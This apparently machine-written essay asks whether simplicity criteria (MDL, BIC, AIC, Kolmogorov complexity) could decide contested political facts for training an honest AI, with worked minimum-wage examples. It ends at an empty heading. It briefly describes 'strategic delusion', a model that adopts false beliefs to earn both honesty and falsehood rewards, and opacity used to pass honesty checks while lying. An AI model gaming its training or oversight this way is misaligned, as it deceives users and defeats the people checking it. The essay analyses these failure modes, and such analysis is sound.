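# Can simplicity criteria decide the disputed factual claims an honest AI must make?

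## What should an honest AI say when the facts are politically disputed?

Developers train large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to be honest. On most factual questions, nobody disputes what honesty requires. A trainer can look up the boiling point of ethanol and reward the model for giving it. Politically disputed questions are harder, such as whether immigration lowers wages or whether crime has risen under the present government. An answer to these questions can be right or wrong, but political camps disagree about which answers are right, and so do the people a developer might hire to grade them. A claim of this sort is a contested factual claim, and an AI that has to respond to one needs some standard of what is true.

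An honest AI might settle disputed factual claims with a simplicity criterion, a formal rule that scores competing explanations by how well they fit the data and how briefly one can state them. Whether such a rule could work depends on what we need it to do, and on what is wrong with the people and institutions that settle these claims now.

AI already handles many conversations about politics. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of American conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics on Election Day. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), which counted 250,000 conversations, puts the share at 5.75% in an ordinary week earlier in the autumn. Only about 0.01% of that week's conversations were requests to be told whom or what to vote for. Most people wanted information. Judging by these figures, a chatbot influences politics mainly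 through what it tells people about the facts.

### Honesty, truthfulness and the truth target

Honesty and truthfulness come apart whenever a speaker is sincerely mistaken. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, a long proposal from researchers at Oxford and OpenAI, define the terms for AI systems as follows. For every statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
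- Honest: if the system states S, then the system believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true.

A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful. An honest system with false beliefs will state falsehoods, and do so honestly. (A system that has no beliefs and never speaks meets all three conditions, so a developer has to train for useful answers as well.)

Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as the public standard. There is no agreed way to identify a neural network's beliefs, and a developer who wanted a system to lie and still pass an honesty check could make it too opaque to have identifiable beliefs. They also describe a loophole they call strategic delusion. If training rewards both honesty and a certain falsehood, the system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood.

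Because of strategic delusion, training an AI for honesty still requires deciding what is true. In training, graders (human or automated) score a model's answers, and the model shifts towards answers that score well. The answer or probability that earns the reward is the truth target. Training for truthfulness needs one because graders cannot check statements against the world directly and have to compare them with labels. Training for honesty needs one too, because graders who cannot inspect beliefs cannot simply reward statements that match them, and must test honesty on questions where they think they already know the answer. If their labels on the minimum wage are wrong, the model learns either to say what it does not believe or to believe what the graders do. A working lie detector for AI would help only with the first of these outcomes because, as Evans and colleagues point out, a system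 that believes its own errors would pass.

### Descriptions, causes and definitions

"Has crime risen?" is a descriptive question, but crime is hard to measure. Police records miss crimes that victims never report. Household surveys pick up many of those, but they depend on memory and exclude murder, because its victims can't be interviewed. The two sources can show different trends, and a partisan can quote whichever suits. Still, once people agree on a place, a period and a measure, the question has a numerical answer.

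Whether a minimum wage cuts employment is a causal question, which makes it harder to answer. It compares employment after a rise in the minimum wage with what employment would have been without the rise, which nobody can observe. Economists estimate this from similar places or from earlier trends, and the estimate depends on the comparison they choose, so better record-keeping can only partly resolve the dispute.

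Other disputes are about definitions. The official American count generally treats people without a job as unemployed only if they are available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks, so it leaves out someone who gave up looking last year. Two economists can agree about every person's situation and still report different totals if they define unemployment differently. Evans and colleagues give the example of Everest, which is the tallest mountain in the world but does not have the largest volume, so the claim that it is the "biggest" is true on one reading and false on another. They would have evaluators score each reading separately and weight it by how likely a listener is to understand the claim that way. In practice, an AI should give the definition along with the number.

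Factual standards cannot settle disputes about values. Employment figures, for example, cannot settle whether higher pay for some workers is worth lost jobs for others. But real arguments mix questions of fact and value. "The minimum wage hurts the poor" contains a causal claim about jobs and incomes, a decision about who counts as poor, and a judgement about which losses matter most. Someone has to separate these parts before applying a standard of truth to any of them.

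### Negligent falsehoods

Evans and colleagues observe that nobody can penalise exactly the false statements, because nobody knows exactly which statements are false. They therefore propose penalising negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised that likelihood.

The acceptable risk that a claim is false depends on the setting and on how confidently the claim is worded. A claim that is probably true can still fail if the system states it as certain. To judge whether the system could feasibly have been more accurate, evaluators could compare its statement with what other AI systems built for similar purposes would say in the same situation. *Truthful AI* gives the example of a system that sells hats and claims that they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only the UVB part. If nearly every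 other system in the trade would have been more accurate, even if only by admitting ignorance, the claim was negligent. Where no comparable systems exist, evaluators could score statements for accuracy from 0 to 1 and train benchmark systems to predict those scores. A statement would then count as negligent if the evaluators and the benchmark both scored it below a threshold.

The scheme needs institutions to certify systems before release and to adjudicate particular statements when somebody challenges them afterwards. Evans and colleagues leave open who would sit on these bodies, but mention panels of experts, AI systems, and decentralised arrangements modelled on Wikipedia or on prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. Cheap automated checks would handle most cases and leave money for thorough inquiries into a few.

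They give the effect of minimum wages as an example of a question on which informed people confidently contradict each other without any of them making an obvious mistake. For such questions, they suggest that evaluators treat overconfidence as the fault. By that standard, an AI would be negligent if it said "Having a high minimum wage does not reduce employment." It could say instead that minimum wage laws do not seem to reduce employment much in most places, and add that many people read the evidence differently. A statement can be overconfident even if it gives a probability. An AI that announced, after weighing all the evidence, that God is exactly 72% likely to exist would be making a very confident statement, because it would be implying that there is no point in looking further.

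This rule has the advantage that evaluators do not have to settle the economics, and the AI can still report surveys of economists and summarise the arguments. But it is an incomplete guide to training, because a hedged statement that minimum wages *do* seem to cut employment would also pass. The rule limits how confident the AI can be but does not specify which answer is true, so it does not help a developer who has to reward one of the two hedged answers. Somebody also has to decide which questions are settled enough to answer plainly. Evans and colleagues would look at whether the vast majority of those who investigate a question thoroughly agree on it, but on a politicised topic the camps also disagree about who has investigated thoroughly.

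### Capture

By the proposal's own account, its worst failure would be political capture of the evaluators. In a politicised field, people with power over an adjudicating body appoint sympathetic judges, who issue slanted rulings. Later judges cite those rulings as precedent, or rely on AI systems that the same body has certified as truthful, so the slant can outlast the people who introduced it. Someone usually has a motive, such as a governing party that wants its scandals kept quiet or a company that wants to hide its environmental record. Capture threatens easy questions as well as hard ones like the minimum wage. A captured body could also get evolution versus intelligent design wrong, even though the evidence is clear.

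Evans and colleagues propose several protections. Adjudicators should base their rulings on outside evidence and keep revising them. AI systems should remain free to voice almost any opinion with suitable caveats. There might also be several evaluating bodies, or decentralised ones, though they concede that with more bodies, somebody is more likely to capture at least one.

Decentralisation looks like a weaker protection than Evans and colleagues hoped. Wikipedia and academia are both decentralised, and both attract steady complaints of left-wing bias. Whether or not the complaints are fair, a body that much of the public distrusts cannot settle a dispute. Prediction markets and open-source software projects have better reputations, but they deal with questions whose answers soon become clear. Accuracy does not guarantee trust either. Evans and colleagues recall that Fox News lost trust among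 Trump supporters after it correctly called the 2020 election for Biden.

A rule that needs no judges is appealing because nobody could fill a panel with allies. If the truth target came from a published formula applied to published data, each camp could rerun the calculation and get the same number. People would also have to commit to the rule before they knew whom it would favour. They would still have to choose the data, the competing models and how to write those models down, and an interested party could skew any of these choices. The rule therefore moves discretion to an earlier stage, but makes it visible there, so opponents can contest each choice.

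### What developers and governments ask for now

No large developer has adopted such a rule, but they do have written standards of conduct. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training, the company asks Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true. Anthropic calls this being "truthful", while Evans and colleagues would call it honesty. Claude should also be calibrated, which means roughly that its confidence should match the evidence, even when the evidence conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. Anthropic counts deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy as "epistemic cowardice" and a breach of honesty.

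Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to rightly see Claude as fair. By default, Claude should use neutral terms and not share its personal opinions on issues such as abortion. It should stay factually accurate on politically sensitive topics and present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus.

Under these rules, Claude may not dodge a question about the minimum wage or simply repeat what a government department has concluded. If there is no empirical consensus, it should lay out the competing views. But Anthropic leaves Claude to judge whether a consensus exists and how far the evidence favours one side, so the answer depends on whatever judgement training has produced. *Claude's Constitution* sets no truth target for that judgement. On the document's web page in late November 2026, Anthropic still called it the final authority on its vision for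 Claude.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the commentator thezvi, lists the rules of the February 2025 version, which include assuming an objective point of view, presenting perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum, and not lying. All three are "user level" defaults, which users can change. In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe (2026) released OpenAI's suite of tests for how well its models follow the Spec, which covers honesty and factuality among many other topics. Because such tests measure how well a model follows a document, their verdict on a contested factual claim can be no more accurate than the answer the test's writers took to be correct.

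In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order barring federal agencies from buying AI systems that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas" (Fortune, 2025). The order named diversity, equity and inclusion initiatives as a threat to reliable AI and set two principles for suppliers, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In December 2025, the White House budget office gave agencies guidance on writing these principles into contracts.

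Few people would object to either principle in the abstract. But officials have to decide when an answer has sacrificed accuracy to ideology, and they work for an administration that takes a side in many of the disputes. David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI, had publicly accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology. Under a different administration the accusations might run the other way, but officials would still be judging disputes in which their administration had a side, which is what worried Evans and colleagues.

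### Even-handedness measures symmetry

Faced with accusations of bias, developers have published test scores. Anthropic gives a model prompts that express views from across the political spectrum and compares how it handles them, according to the company's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). A model that defends one position at length and gives the opposing one a single sentence scores badly. In April 2026, Anthropic's models at the time scored 95% and 96%, according to AI Productivity. By October, three newer Claude models had reached 99%, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run site, found no published count of prompt pairs or margin of error for the 99%. It ran its own 36 mirror-image pairs through two of the models, and a judge from outside Anthropic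 rated between 34 and 36 of them even-handed. That is consistent with a high score, though 36 pairs are too few to distinguish 99% from 95%. In October 2025, OpenAI described its own political-bias test, which lowers a model's score for faults such as voicing political opinions as its own or covering one side more fully than the other.

Even symmetry takes judgement to measure. Anthropic normally uses Claude models as graders, but its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports a rerun on 250 prompts with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the grader. The results differed most for Meta's Llama 4. Inspection showed that GPT-5 had sometimes passed a pair of replies as even-handed when one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

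Suppose the graders agreed perfectly. One user asks a model to explain why minimum wages cut employment, another asks it to explain why they do not, and the model writes two essays of equal length, courtesy and care. The model would earn full marks whether or not minimum wages cut employment, because the comparison does not test whether either essay is true. Two essays with equally many invented statistics might also earn full marks.

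Symmetry can conflict with accuracy when a user asks a direct factual question. If someone asks whether the murder rate fell last year, the correct answer will please one camp, and there is no reason to expect correct answers to divide evenly between camps over many topics. A model trained hard for symmetry on such questions could learn to soften true answers. Symmetry is still worth measuring when users ask for the best case for a position or when the dispute is about values, and Anthropic lists factual accuracy as a separate requirement. But a developer could reach 100% on even-handedness and still not know which answers to reward on contested factual claims.

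### Likelihood, Bayes factors and bits

A standard for such claims has to measure how far the evidence favours one answer over another. Statisticians have terms for this, and the simplicity criteria are defined in those terms.

A statistical model assigns a probability to every possible set of data. In an invented example, ten counties raise their minimum wage, and each has a neighbour across a state line that does not. A researcher records whether employment in each of the ten falls behind employment in the neighbouring county over the following year. The "no effect" model gives each county a 50% chance of falling behind, while the "job loss" model gives each an 80% chance. Both models treat the counties as independent. Seven of the ten counties fall behind.

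The likelihood of a model is the probability that it gave to the data that actually occurred. For this particular run of results:

No effect: 0.5^10 = 0.00098

Job loss: 0.8^7 × 0.2^3 = 0.00168

Both numbers are tiny, since any exact run of ten results is improbable in advance. What matters is their ratio, 1.72, which is the Bayes factor: the data are 1.72 times more probable under "job loss" than under "no effect". (When a model contains a number that the data could adjust, the Bayes factor uses the likelihood averaged over the possible values of that number, weighted by how plausible each value was beforehand.)

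Bayes's rule turns this into a change of opinion:

odds after the data = odds before the data × Bayes factor

A person who started at even odds ends at 1.72 to 1, or about 63% in favour of job loss. A sceptic who started at 20% ends at 30%, and a believer who started at 80% ends at 87%. A result of seven counties out of ten therefore changes their views only a little. If 70 out of 100 counties fell behind, the Bayes factor would be about 224, which would take the sceptic to 98% and the believer to 99.9%. Enough data can overwhelm the opinions people start with. It does so here because both people accept that these are the only two models worth considering and that the counties are independent. In a political dispute, the two sides may not accept either assumption.

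The same quantities can be written in bits. An event of probability p corresponds to −log2(p) bits, so the result of a fair coin toss is one bit, and each halving of the probability adds another. The data from the ten counties come to 10 bits under "no effect" and 9.22 bits under "job loss". Fewer bits mean that the data were less surprising under that hypothesis. The difference, 0.78 bits, is the Bayes factor on a logarithmic scale. This scale is convenient because bits add where probabilities multiply, so the hundred counties give 7.8 bits.

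The evidence from even-handedness scores can also be measured on this scale. If a score of 99% is equally probable whichever side is right about the minimum wage, its Bayes factor on that question is 1, so it provides zero bits of evidence.

Someone who has already seen the results can propose a third model in which each county has a 70% chance of falling behind. Its likelihood is 0.00222, higher than that of either rival, because the 70% was chosen to match the data. If models are judged by fit alone, the one with the most room for such tailoring can always win. Simplicity criteria differ mainly in how much they penalize that flexibility.

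## How do simplicity criteria turn data into a verdict?

When the evidence is moderate, the size of the penalty decides the outcome. In an invented example, researchers follow 50 states over 10 years, during which some raise their minimum wage, to learn whether the increases affected teenage employment. They fit two models, both of which account for each state's usual level of employment and for national changes from year to year. The second model has one more parameter, an adjustable number for the effect of a higher minimum wage. The best estimate of that effect is a fall of 1.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.5.

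The t-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error, is therefore 2.2, and the p-value is about 0.03. If the policy did nothing, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about 3% of the time. Adding the effect to the model raises twice the natural logarithm of the likelihood by 4.84, which is 2.2 squared. Some improvement was inevitable, because the larger model can always match the smaller one's fit by setting the effect to zero. Whether 4.84 is enough to justify adding the effect depends on the criterion.

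### Probabilities as code lengths

The minimum description length (MDL) principle treats choosing between models as a data compression problem. A sender must transmit the data to a receiver as a string of 0s and 1s, using a code they agreed on beforehand. A good code gives short strings to the results they expect and long strings to the rest.

Short strings are scarce, since there are only two strings of one bit, four of two bits and so on. The receiver also has to know where each codeword ends, so no codeword may be the beginning of another. Under that condition, the code lengths L of all possible results must satisfy the Kraft inequality:

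sum of 2^(−L) ≤ 1

Probabilities obey the same constraint, so every code corresponds to a set of probabilities, and vice versa. A result with probability p gets a codeword of −log2(p) bits, rounded up. Grünwald calls this correspondence the most important observation in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. People using MDL need only the codeword lengths and don't transmit anything, and in practice they ignore the rounding.

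The sender and receiver have to fix the code before they see the data, because anyone who has seen the data could devise a code that represents them as "1". With a code fixed in advance, the chance of shortening a run of fair coin tosses by more than 20 bits is below one in a million, because so few strings are short enough. Substantial compression is therefore evidence that the data contain a pattern.

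### Two-part codes

Jorma Rissanen, who introduced MDL in 1978, had the sender transmit a message in two parts. The total length is

L(H) + L(D|H)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe a hypothesis H, and L(D|H) is the number needed to describe the data D with its help, which is −log2 P(D|H). MDL selects the hypothesis with the smallest total.

This rule counts against a hypothesis tailored to the ten counties, seven of which fell behind their neighbours. If the hypothesis gives each county a 70% chance of falling behind, the data take 8.81 bits, compared with 10 under "no effect" and 9.22 under "job loss". But the receiver cannot decode the message without knowing that the figure is 70%. Ten counties allow eleven possible proportions, from 0 to 10 out of ten, so naming one takes log2(11) = 3.46 bits. That brings the total to 12.27 bits, and the tailored hypothesis ranks last.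 "Job loss" doesn't need these extra bits because the two parties fixed its 80% in advance.

Grünwald argues that −log2 P(D|H) is the only reasonable length for the second part. The first part is more of a problem because the same hypothesis can be short in one code and long in another. Early users of MDL often picked whatever code seemed sensible.

Stating the minimum-wage effect to many decimal places lengthens the first part of the message, but rounding it too coarsely worsens the fit and lengthens the second part. Values much closer together than the standard error fit the data almost equally well, and the standard error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. Stating the parameter to about that precision takes ½ log2(n) bits, plus a small constant. A finer spacing of 1/n would take about twice as many bits with no real gain in fit.

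With 500 observations, one for each state in each year, encoding the parameter takes 4.48 bits. It shortens the description of the data by 3.49 bits, which is the gain of 4.84 halved and converted to base 2. Including the effect makes the whole message about one bit longer, so the shortest two-part code leaves the effect out.

### Universal codes

Later versions of MDL don't describe the parameters separately. They use a single universal code for the whole model, meaning the family of hypotheses that its parameters allow. A universal code compresses any data set nearly as well as the hypothesis in the family that compresses that data set best.

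A single code cannot do quite as well as the model's best member on every result. The ten counties have 1,024 possible results. If each result is assigned its probability under the proportion that fits it best, the probabilities add up to 4.66, but they cannot add up to more than 1. Dividing each by 4.66 brings the total to 1 and adds log2(4.66) = 2.22 bits to every code length. This gives the normalized maximum likelihood code. The 2.22 bits are the model's parametric complexity, a measure of how many different patterns the model can fit. The county data now take 11.03 bits under the adjustable model, which is less than the 12.27 bits under the two-part code but more than the 10 bits under "no effect."

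Parametric complexity depends on a model's form as well as on how many parameters it has. Grünwald illustrates this with two formulas, Stevens's and Fechner's, for how perceived brightness depends on the intensity of light. Each has two parameters. When Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated many samples of four points from Fechner's formula and fitted both formulas to each sample, Stevens's fitted better in 67% of the trials. Counting parameters would not reveal this difference in flexibility, but normalized maximum likelihood penalizes Stevens's formula more heavily.

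Another universal code, the Bayesian mixture, uses the same averaged likelihood as the Bayes factor. If every proportion from 0 to 1 was equally plausible beforehand, the county data have an average probability of 1/1,320, which gives a code length of 10.37 bits. This is shorter than the normalized maximum likelihood code for the same data. If all ten counties had fallen behind, however, the mixture would have needed 3.46 bits and normalized maximum likelihood 2.22. Normalized maximum likelihood minimizes the worst-case excess over the code length under the best-fitting proportion.

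Even writing down a sensible code for a neural network's millions of parameters is difficult. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, use a prequential code, which encodes each batch of data with the predictions of a model trained on the earlier batches. The receiver can repeat the training, so the sender doesn't have to transmit the parameters. The total code length therefore also measures how well the model predicts each batch before training on it.

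### Deriving BIC

The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which Schwarz proposed in 1978, is an approximation to the Bayesian mixture. The averaged likelihood, also called the marginal likelihood, is

p(D|M) = ∫ p(D|θ, M) w(θ) dθ

Here θ stands for the parameters of model M, and the prior w(θ) supplies the weights in the average. A flexible model spreads its prior over many values, most of which fit badly, so the averaging penalizes it without a separate penalty term. As *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains, simple models therefore have the higher marginal likelihood unless the data support more complexity.

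The integral usually has no exact formula. Laplace's method approximates it in three steps.

1. Near the best-fitting value θ̂, the logarithm of the likelihood looks like an upside-down parabola, so the likelihood itself looks like a bell curve. Its width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.
2. With enough data the curve is so narrow that the prior hardly varies across it, and w(θ̂) can stand in for w(θ).
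3. The integral is then w(θ̂) times the area under the bell curve.

For a single parameter this gives

p(D|M) ≈ L × w(θ̂) × √(2π / nI)

where L is the likelihood at its peak and I, the Fisher information, measures how much one observation reveals about the parameter. For k parameters, taking logarithms and multiplying by −2 gives

−2 ln p(D|M) ≈ k ln n − 2 ln L + [ln |I| − k ln 2π − 2 ln w(θ̂)]

The terms in square brackets stay roughly constant as the data accumulate, while the others grow. Schwarz's criterion leaves them out:

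BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

A lower BIC is better, and the difference between two models' BICs is roughly twice the logarithm of their Bayes factor. In the panel, the penalty for including the effect is ln 500 = 6.21, which exceeds the gain in fit of 4.84 by 1.37. BIC therefore rejects the effect, with a Bayes factor of e^(1.37/2), or about 2, in favour of "no effect". This matches the two-part code's one-bit preference for "no effect", because ½ log2(n) bits and ln n are the same penalty in different units.

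### The prior inside BIC

BIC appears to need no prior, which *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) counts as its practical advantage. In exchange, it approximates the Bayes factor only roughly. The error from the terms it omits does not shrink as researchers collect more data, so the estimated Bayes factor can remain wrong by a constant multiple.

The error largely disappears under the unit information prior, which contains as much information as a single observation. If this prior is a bell curve centred on the estimate, w(θ̂) = √(I/2π) for one parameter, and the terms in square brackets cancel exactly. *Information-based inference for singular models and finite sample sizes* (2015) gives a more intuitive interpretation, in which the analyst uses about one observation to form the prior and judges the models on the rest.

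In the panel, this prior is very wide. The standard error from a single observation is √500, or about 22, times the standard error from all 500, so the prior has a standard deviation of 22 × 0.5, or about 11 percentage points. A researcher who uses BIC is reasoning as though, before the study, it would have been unremarkable for an ordinary minimum-wage increase to raise or lower teenage employment by ten points, which is an odd thing to believe.

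A prior that expects a smaller effect reverses the verdict. If the researcher expected an effect of around one point in either direction (a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1), the Bayes factor is about 3.1 in favour of the effect. No other bell-shaped prior centred on zero gives the effect noticeably more support. So even on favourable assumptions, a p-value of 0.03 here is evidence of only about three to one for the effect, and on BIC's assumptions it is weak evidence against it.

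Each camp can rerun the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) and get the same number, but only because both have accepted a prior that neither chose. This weakens the case for a formula that leaves no room for human judgment.

### What counts as an observation

The choice of n is also open to dispute. Ohio's employment this year is close to last year's, so ten annual figures from one state usually provide less information than ten figures from unrelated places. Someone could reasonably count 50 states instead of 500 state-years. The penalty is then ln 50 = 3.91, below 4.84, so BIC accepts the effect, with a Bayes factor of about 1.6 in its favour.

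The two models tie at n = 126, and the verdict changes there. That value is right if each state's ten years carry as much information as about two and a half independent observations. In the derivation, n represents how quickly the peak of the likelihood narrows as data come in, so the right value depends on how strongly the years are correlated within a state, and will often lie between 50 and 500. Two teams could agree on the data, the models and the criterion and still publish opposite conclusions because they chose different values of n.

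### AIC and prediction

Akaike's information criterion, or AIC, dates from 1973 and has a smaller penalty:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

AIC estimates which of the fitted models will best predict new data. A model usually fits the data used to estimate it better than it fits new data, and Akaike showed that its log-likelihood is too high by about one unit per parameter on average. AIC corrects for this with a penalty of one unit per parameter, which becomes two because AIC is conventionally calculated on a doubled scale. On that scale, including the effect improves the fit by 4.84, which exceeds the penalty of 2, so AIC favors including it.

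| Criterion | Penalty for the effect | Smallest t-statistic that passes | Chance of accepting an effect that is really zero | Verdict at t = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 2.00 | 1.41 | 16% | Accept |
| BIC, n = 50 | 3.91 | 1.98 | 5% | Accept |
| BIC, n = 500 | 6.21 | 2.49 | 1% | Reject |

With 50 observations, BIC is nearly equivalent to the conventional 5% significance test. BIC becomes stricter as the number of observations grows, whereas AIC still accepts about one in six effects that do not exist.

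This does not make AIC the worse criterion. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) describes the choice between AIC and BIC as a dilemma. With a fixed number of models, predictions from the model AIC selects approach the best possible predictions faster than those from BIC's choice, by a factor of order log n. BIC is consistent, meaning that if one of the models is true, it eventually settles on the smallest model that contains the truth. In 2005 the statistician Yuhong Yang proved that no method can fully have both advantages. The switch distribution, a newer form of MDL, is consistent and predicts only very slightly worse than AIC. It allows for the possibility that the simple model predicts better at first and the complex one later.

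AIC and BIC therefore support different conclusions about a contested factual claim. If AIC favors a model that includes the minimum-wage effect, including the effect would probably improve predictions of teenage employment in these states. BIC comes closer to addressing whether the effect exists at all.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the universal prior

Counting parameters works for models that differ by a term or two. It is little help in comparing two theories that have nothing in common. In the 1960s Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin independently arrived at a far more general measure, which uses a programming language as the code. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x as

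K(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a universal computer print x and then stop. A string that repeats 0001 2,500 times has low complexity, because a one-line loop prints it. The shortest program that prints the results of 10,000 fair coin tosses almost certainly has to contain the whole list. Switching to another programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant, which is the same for every string but may be large compared with a small data set.

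Solomonoff wanted to fill a gap in Bayes's rule, which tells people how to revise their prior probabilities but not where to get them. His answer, according to *A Short Introduction to Model Selection, Kolmogorov Complexity and Minimum Description Length* (2010), was to give each hypothesis H the weight

2^(−K(H))

when nothing better is available. Under this universal prior, each extra bit of program halves a hypothesis's weight, so it has to at least double the fit to be worthwhile.

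The essay *Occam's Razor* gives the example of a coin that lands HTTHHT. The hypothesis that someone rigged the coin to give exactly this sequence fits the data 64 times better than the hypothesis of a fair coin. But a program for the rigged coin has to store the six results, which takes six bits and divides its prior weight by 64, so the advantage disappears. The essay treats "a witch did it" the same way, because blaming a witch does not shorten the description, which still has to specify the sequence she produced.

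Nobody can compute K in general. Running every program, starting with the shortest, until one prints the data doesn't always work, because some programs run forever and no procedure can always tell these apart from slow ones. No other method can work for every string either. Suppose a program could calculate the complexity of any string. A second program could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is above a million bits. This second program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that, by definition, no program shorter than a million bits can print. So the first program cannot exist.

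The universal prior is uncomputable for the same reason, and so are predictions based on it, which require a sum over all programs. People can instead compare the shortest programs found so far. The length of any program that prints the data is an upper bound on the data's complexity, but nobody can generally tell whether a shorter program exists. In a political dispute, the camp with the better programmers could gain an advantage by working harder to shorten the program for its own theory.

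### How the criteria are related

In bits, Bayes's rule becomes a sum:

−log2 P(H|D) = −log2 P(H) − log2 P(D|H) + constant

With the universal prior, the first term on the right is K(H), and the most probable hypothesis is the one with the shortest two-part description. Vitányi and Li, in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, derive an "ideal" form of MDL from Bayes's rule this way. Practical MDL makes the calculation possible by replacing K(H) with a code for a limited family of hypotheses. BIC simplifies this term further, keeping only ½ log2(n) bits per parameter.

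Grünwald and Roos show that the main practical versions agree up to a constant. For well-behaved models, the two-part code, the Bayesian mixture and normalized maximum likelihood all come to

−log L + (k/2) log n + constant

With enough data, the constant makes no difference to which model wins, so the criteria agree best when the evidence is overwhelming and people need them least. In the 50-state panel, however, the models' scores differ by only about one bit, and a constant can easily be that large.

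Simplicity criteria differ in what they penalize. BIC penalizes the number of parameters. Normalized maximum likelihood also accounts for the form of the equations, which is how it separates Stevens's formula from Fechner's. The universal prior penalizes the complexity of the whole hypothesis, including equations with no adjustable numbers, though any part that two hypotheses share has little effect on the comparison.

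MDL can also penalize the search for a result. Suppose the minimum wage was one of 20 state policies that the researchers could have tested, and they reported the one that stood out. Grünwald and Roos describe a code for such cases, in which the sender first states how many variables the model includes and then which ones. Identifying one policy out of 20 takes log2(20) = 4.32 bits. The parameter takes another 4.48, so the effect would have to shorten the description of the data by 8.80 bits, but it shortens it by only 3.49. Counting states instead of state-years is no longer enough to justify including the effect, because the requirement is still 7.14 bits. BIC in its usual form omits this penalty, so researchers can try many specifications and then report a BIC as though they had tried only two.

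### From a score to a statement

These criteria rank the models that somebody supplied and give the differences between their scores. None of them produces a sentence such as "higher minimum wages reduce teenage employment".

To turn BIC scores into probabilities, one multiplies each model's prior probability by e^(−BIC/2) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the two models have equal prior probabilities, the effect model gets a probability of 33% when n is 500 and 61% when n is 50. These figures assume that one of the two models is right. But teenage employment may already have been falling in the states that later raised their minimum wage. Neither model allows for that, and the calculation would still give 33% when n is 500.

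The result also depends on how many versions of each model are on the list. If the researchers include three nearly identical versions of the "no effect" model and give all four models equal prior weight, the probability of an effect falls from 33% to 14% without any new data. Someone has to choose how to divide the prior among the models, and equal weights are one such choice.

Even a well-founded probability for a model does not establish what the policy did. The parameter measures how employment differed after an increase, adjusting for state and year. Calling that difference the effect of the policy assumes that nothing else changed in those states at the same time. "No effect" also means an effect of exactly zero, and a two-to-one preference for that model does not establish that the effect is zero or even small. The usual 95% interval for the estimate runs from a fall of 0.1 points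 to a fall of 2.1.

An AI trained to repeat the winning model's conclusion would say that raising the minimum wage does not reduce teenage employment. Evans and colleagues would call this negligent because it is far more confident than the evidence allows. The calculation shows only that this panel favours "no effect" by about two to one, if these are the only two models worth considering and both were given equal weight at the start. Rissanen would not have drawn even that conclusion. According to Grünwald, he regarded models as languages for describing regularities in data and saw no place for a "true state of nature" behind them.

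### Averaging instead of choosing

Many Bayesians use model averaging instead of picking a winner: they average the models' estimates, weighting each by its model's probability. In the panel, the effect model estimates a fall of 1.1 points and the other model estimates no fall. The average is a fall of 0.37 points (33% of 1.1) with n = 500 and 0.68 with n = 50. A researcher who picked the winner would report zero in the first case and 1.1 in the second. Averaging reduces the disagreement between the two ways of counting from 1.1 points to about 0.3, and a tiny change in the data can no longer flip the answer from one extreme to the other.

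Averaging also measures uncertainty more accurately. Someone who picks one model and reports its standard error treats the choice of model as certain, although the odds here were only two to one. Averaging includes that doubt in the uncertainty of the final estimate.

MDL's preference for shorter descriptions is also an argument for averaging over hypotheses rather than picking one. A code that averages over hypotheses is never longer than a two-part code that picks one of them using the same prior, because a sum of positive numbers is at least as large as its largest term. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves this for codes based on program length, up to a constant, and notes that the gap closes as the probability concentrates on a single hypothesis. In the panel with n = 500, specifying which of the two models won adds one bit to the winner's own code length,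 while averaging the two adds only 0.41 bits.

Yang's theorem also applies to model averaging, so averaging does not resolve the dilemma between AIC and BIC. An average over two bad models is still bad. The averaged figure of 0.37 is a reasonable basis for a forecast, but it matches neither model's estimate and is a poor answer to someone who asks whether the policy has any effect at all. That question calls for the probability that the policy has an effect.

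A developer can use a probability directly as a truth target. A developer who trusted this panel, the two models and the even prior would reward an AI for saying the chance of an effect is one in three, rather than for a flat "no". But a developer who counted states instead of state-years would reward an answer of three in five.

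## Who has proposed compression as a judge of disputed facts, and how would it work?

People who use simplicity criteria usually compare a few models they wrote themselves. James Bowery, a programmer, would instead try to settle scientific controversies by paying the public to find the shortest program that reproduces all the data in a dispute. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist best known for his work on neural networks, wants AI that is safe to build and would train one to weigh every theory that a program can express. Both expect short descriptions to help separate facts from what people claim.

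### The Hutter Prize

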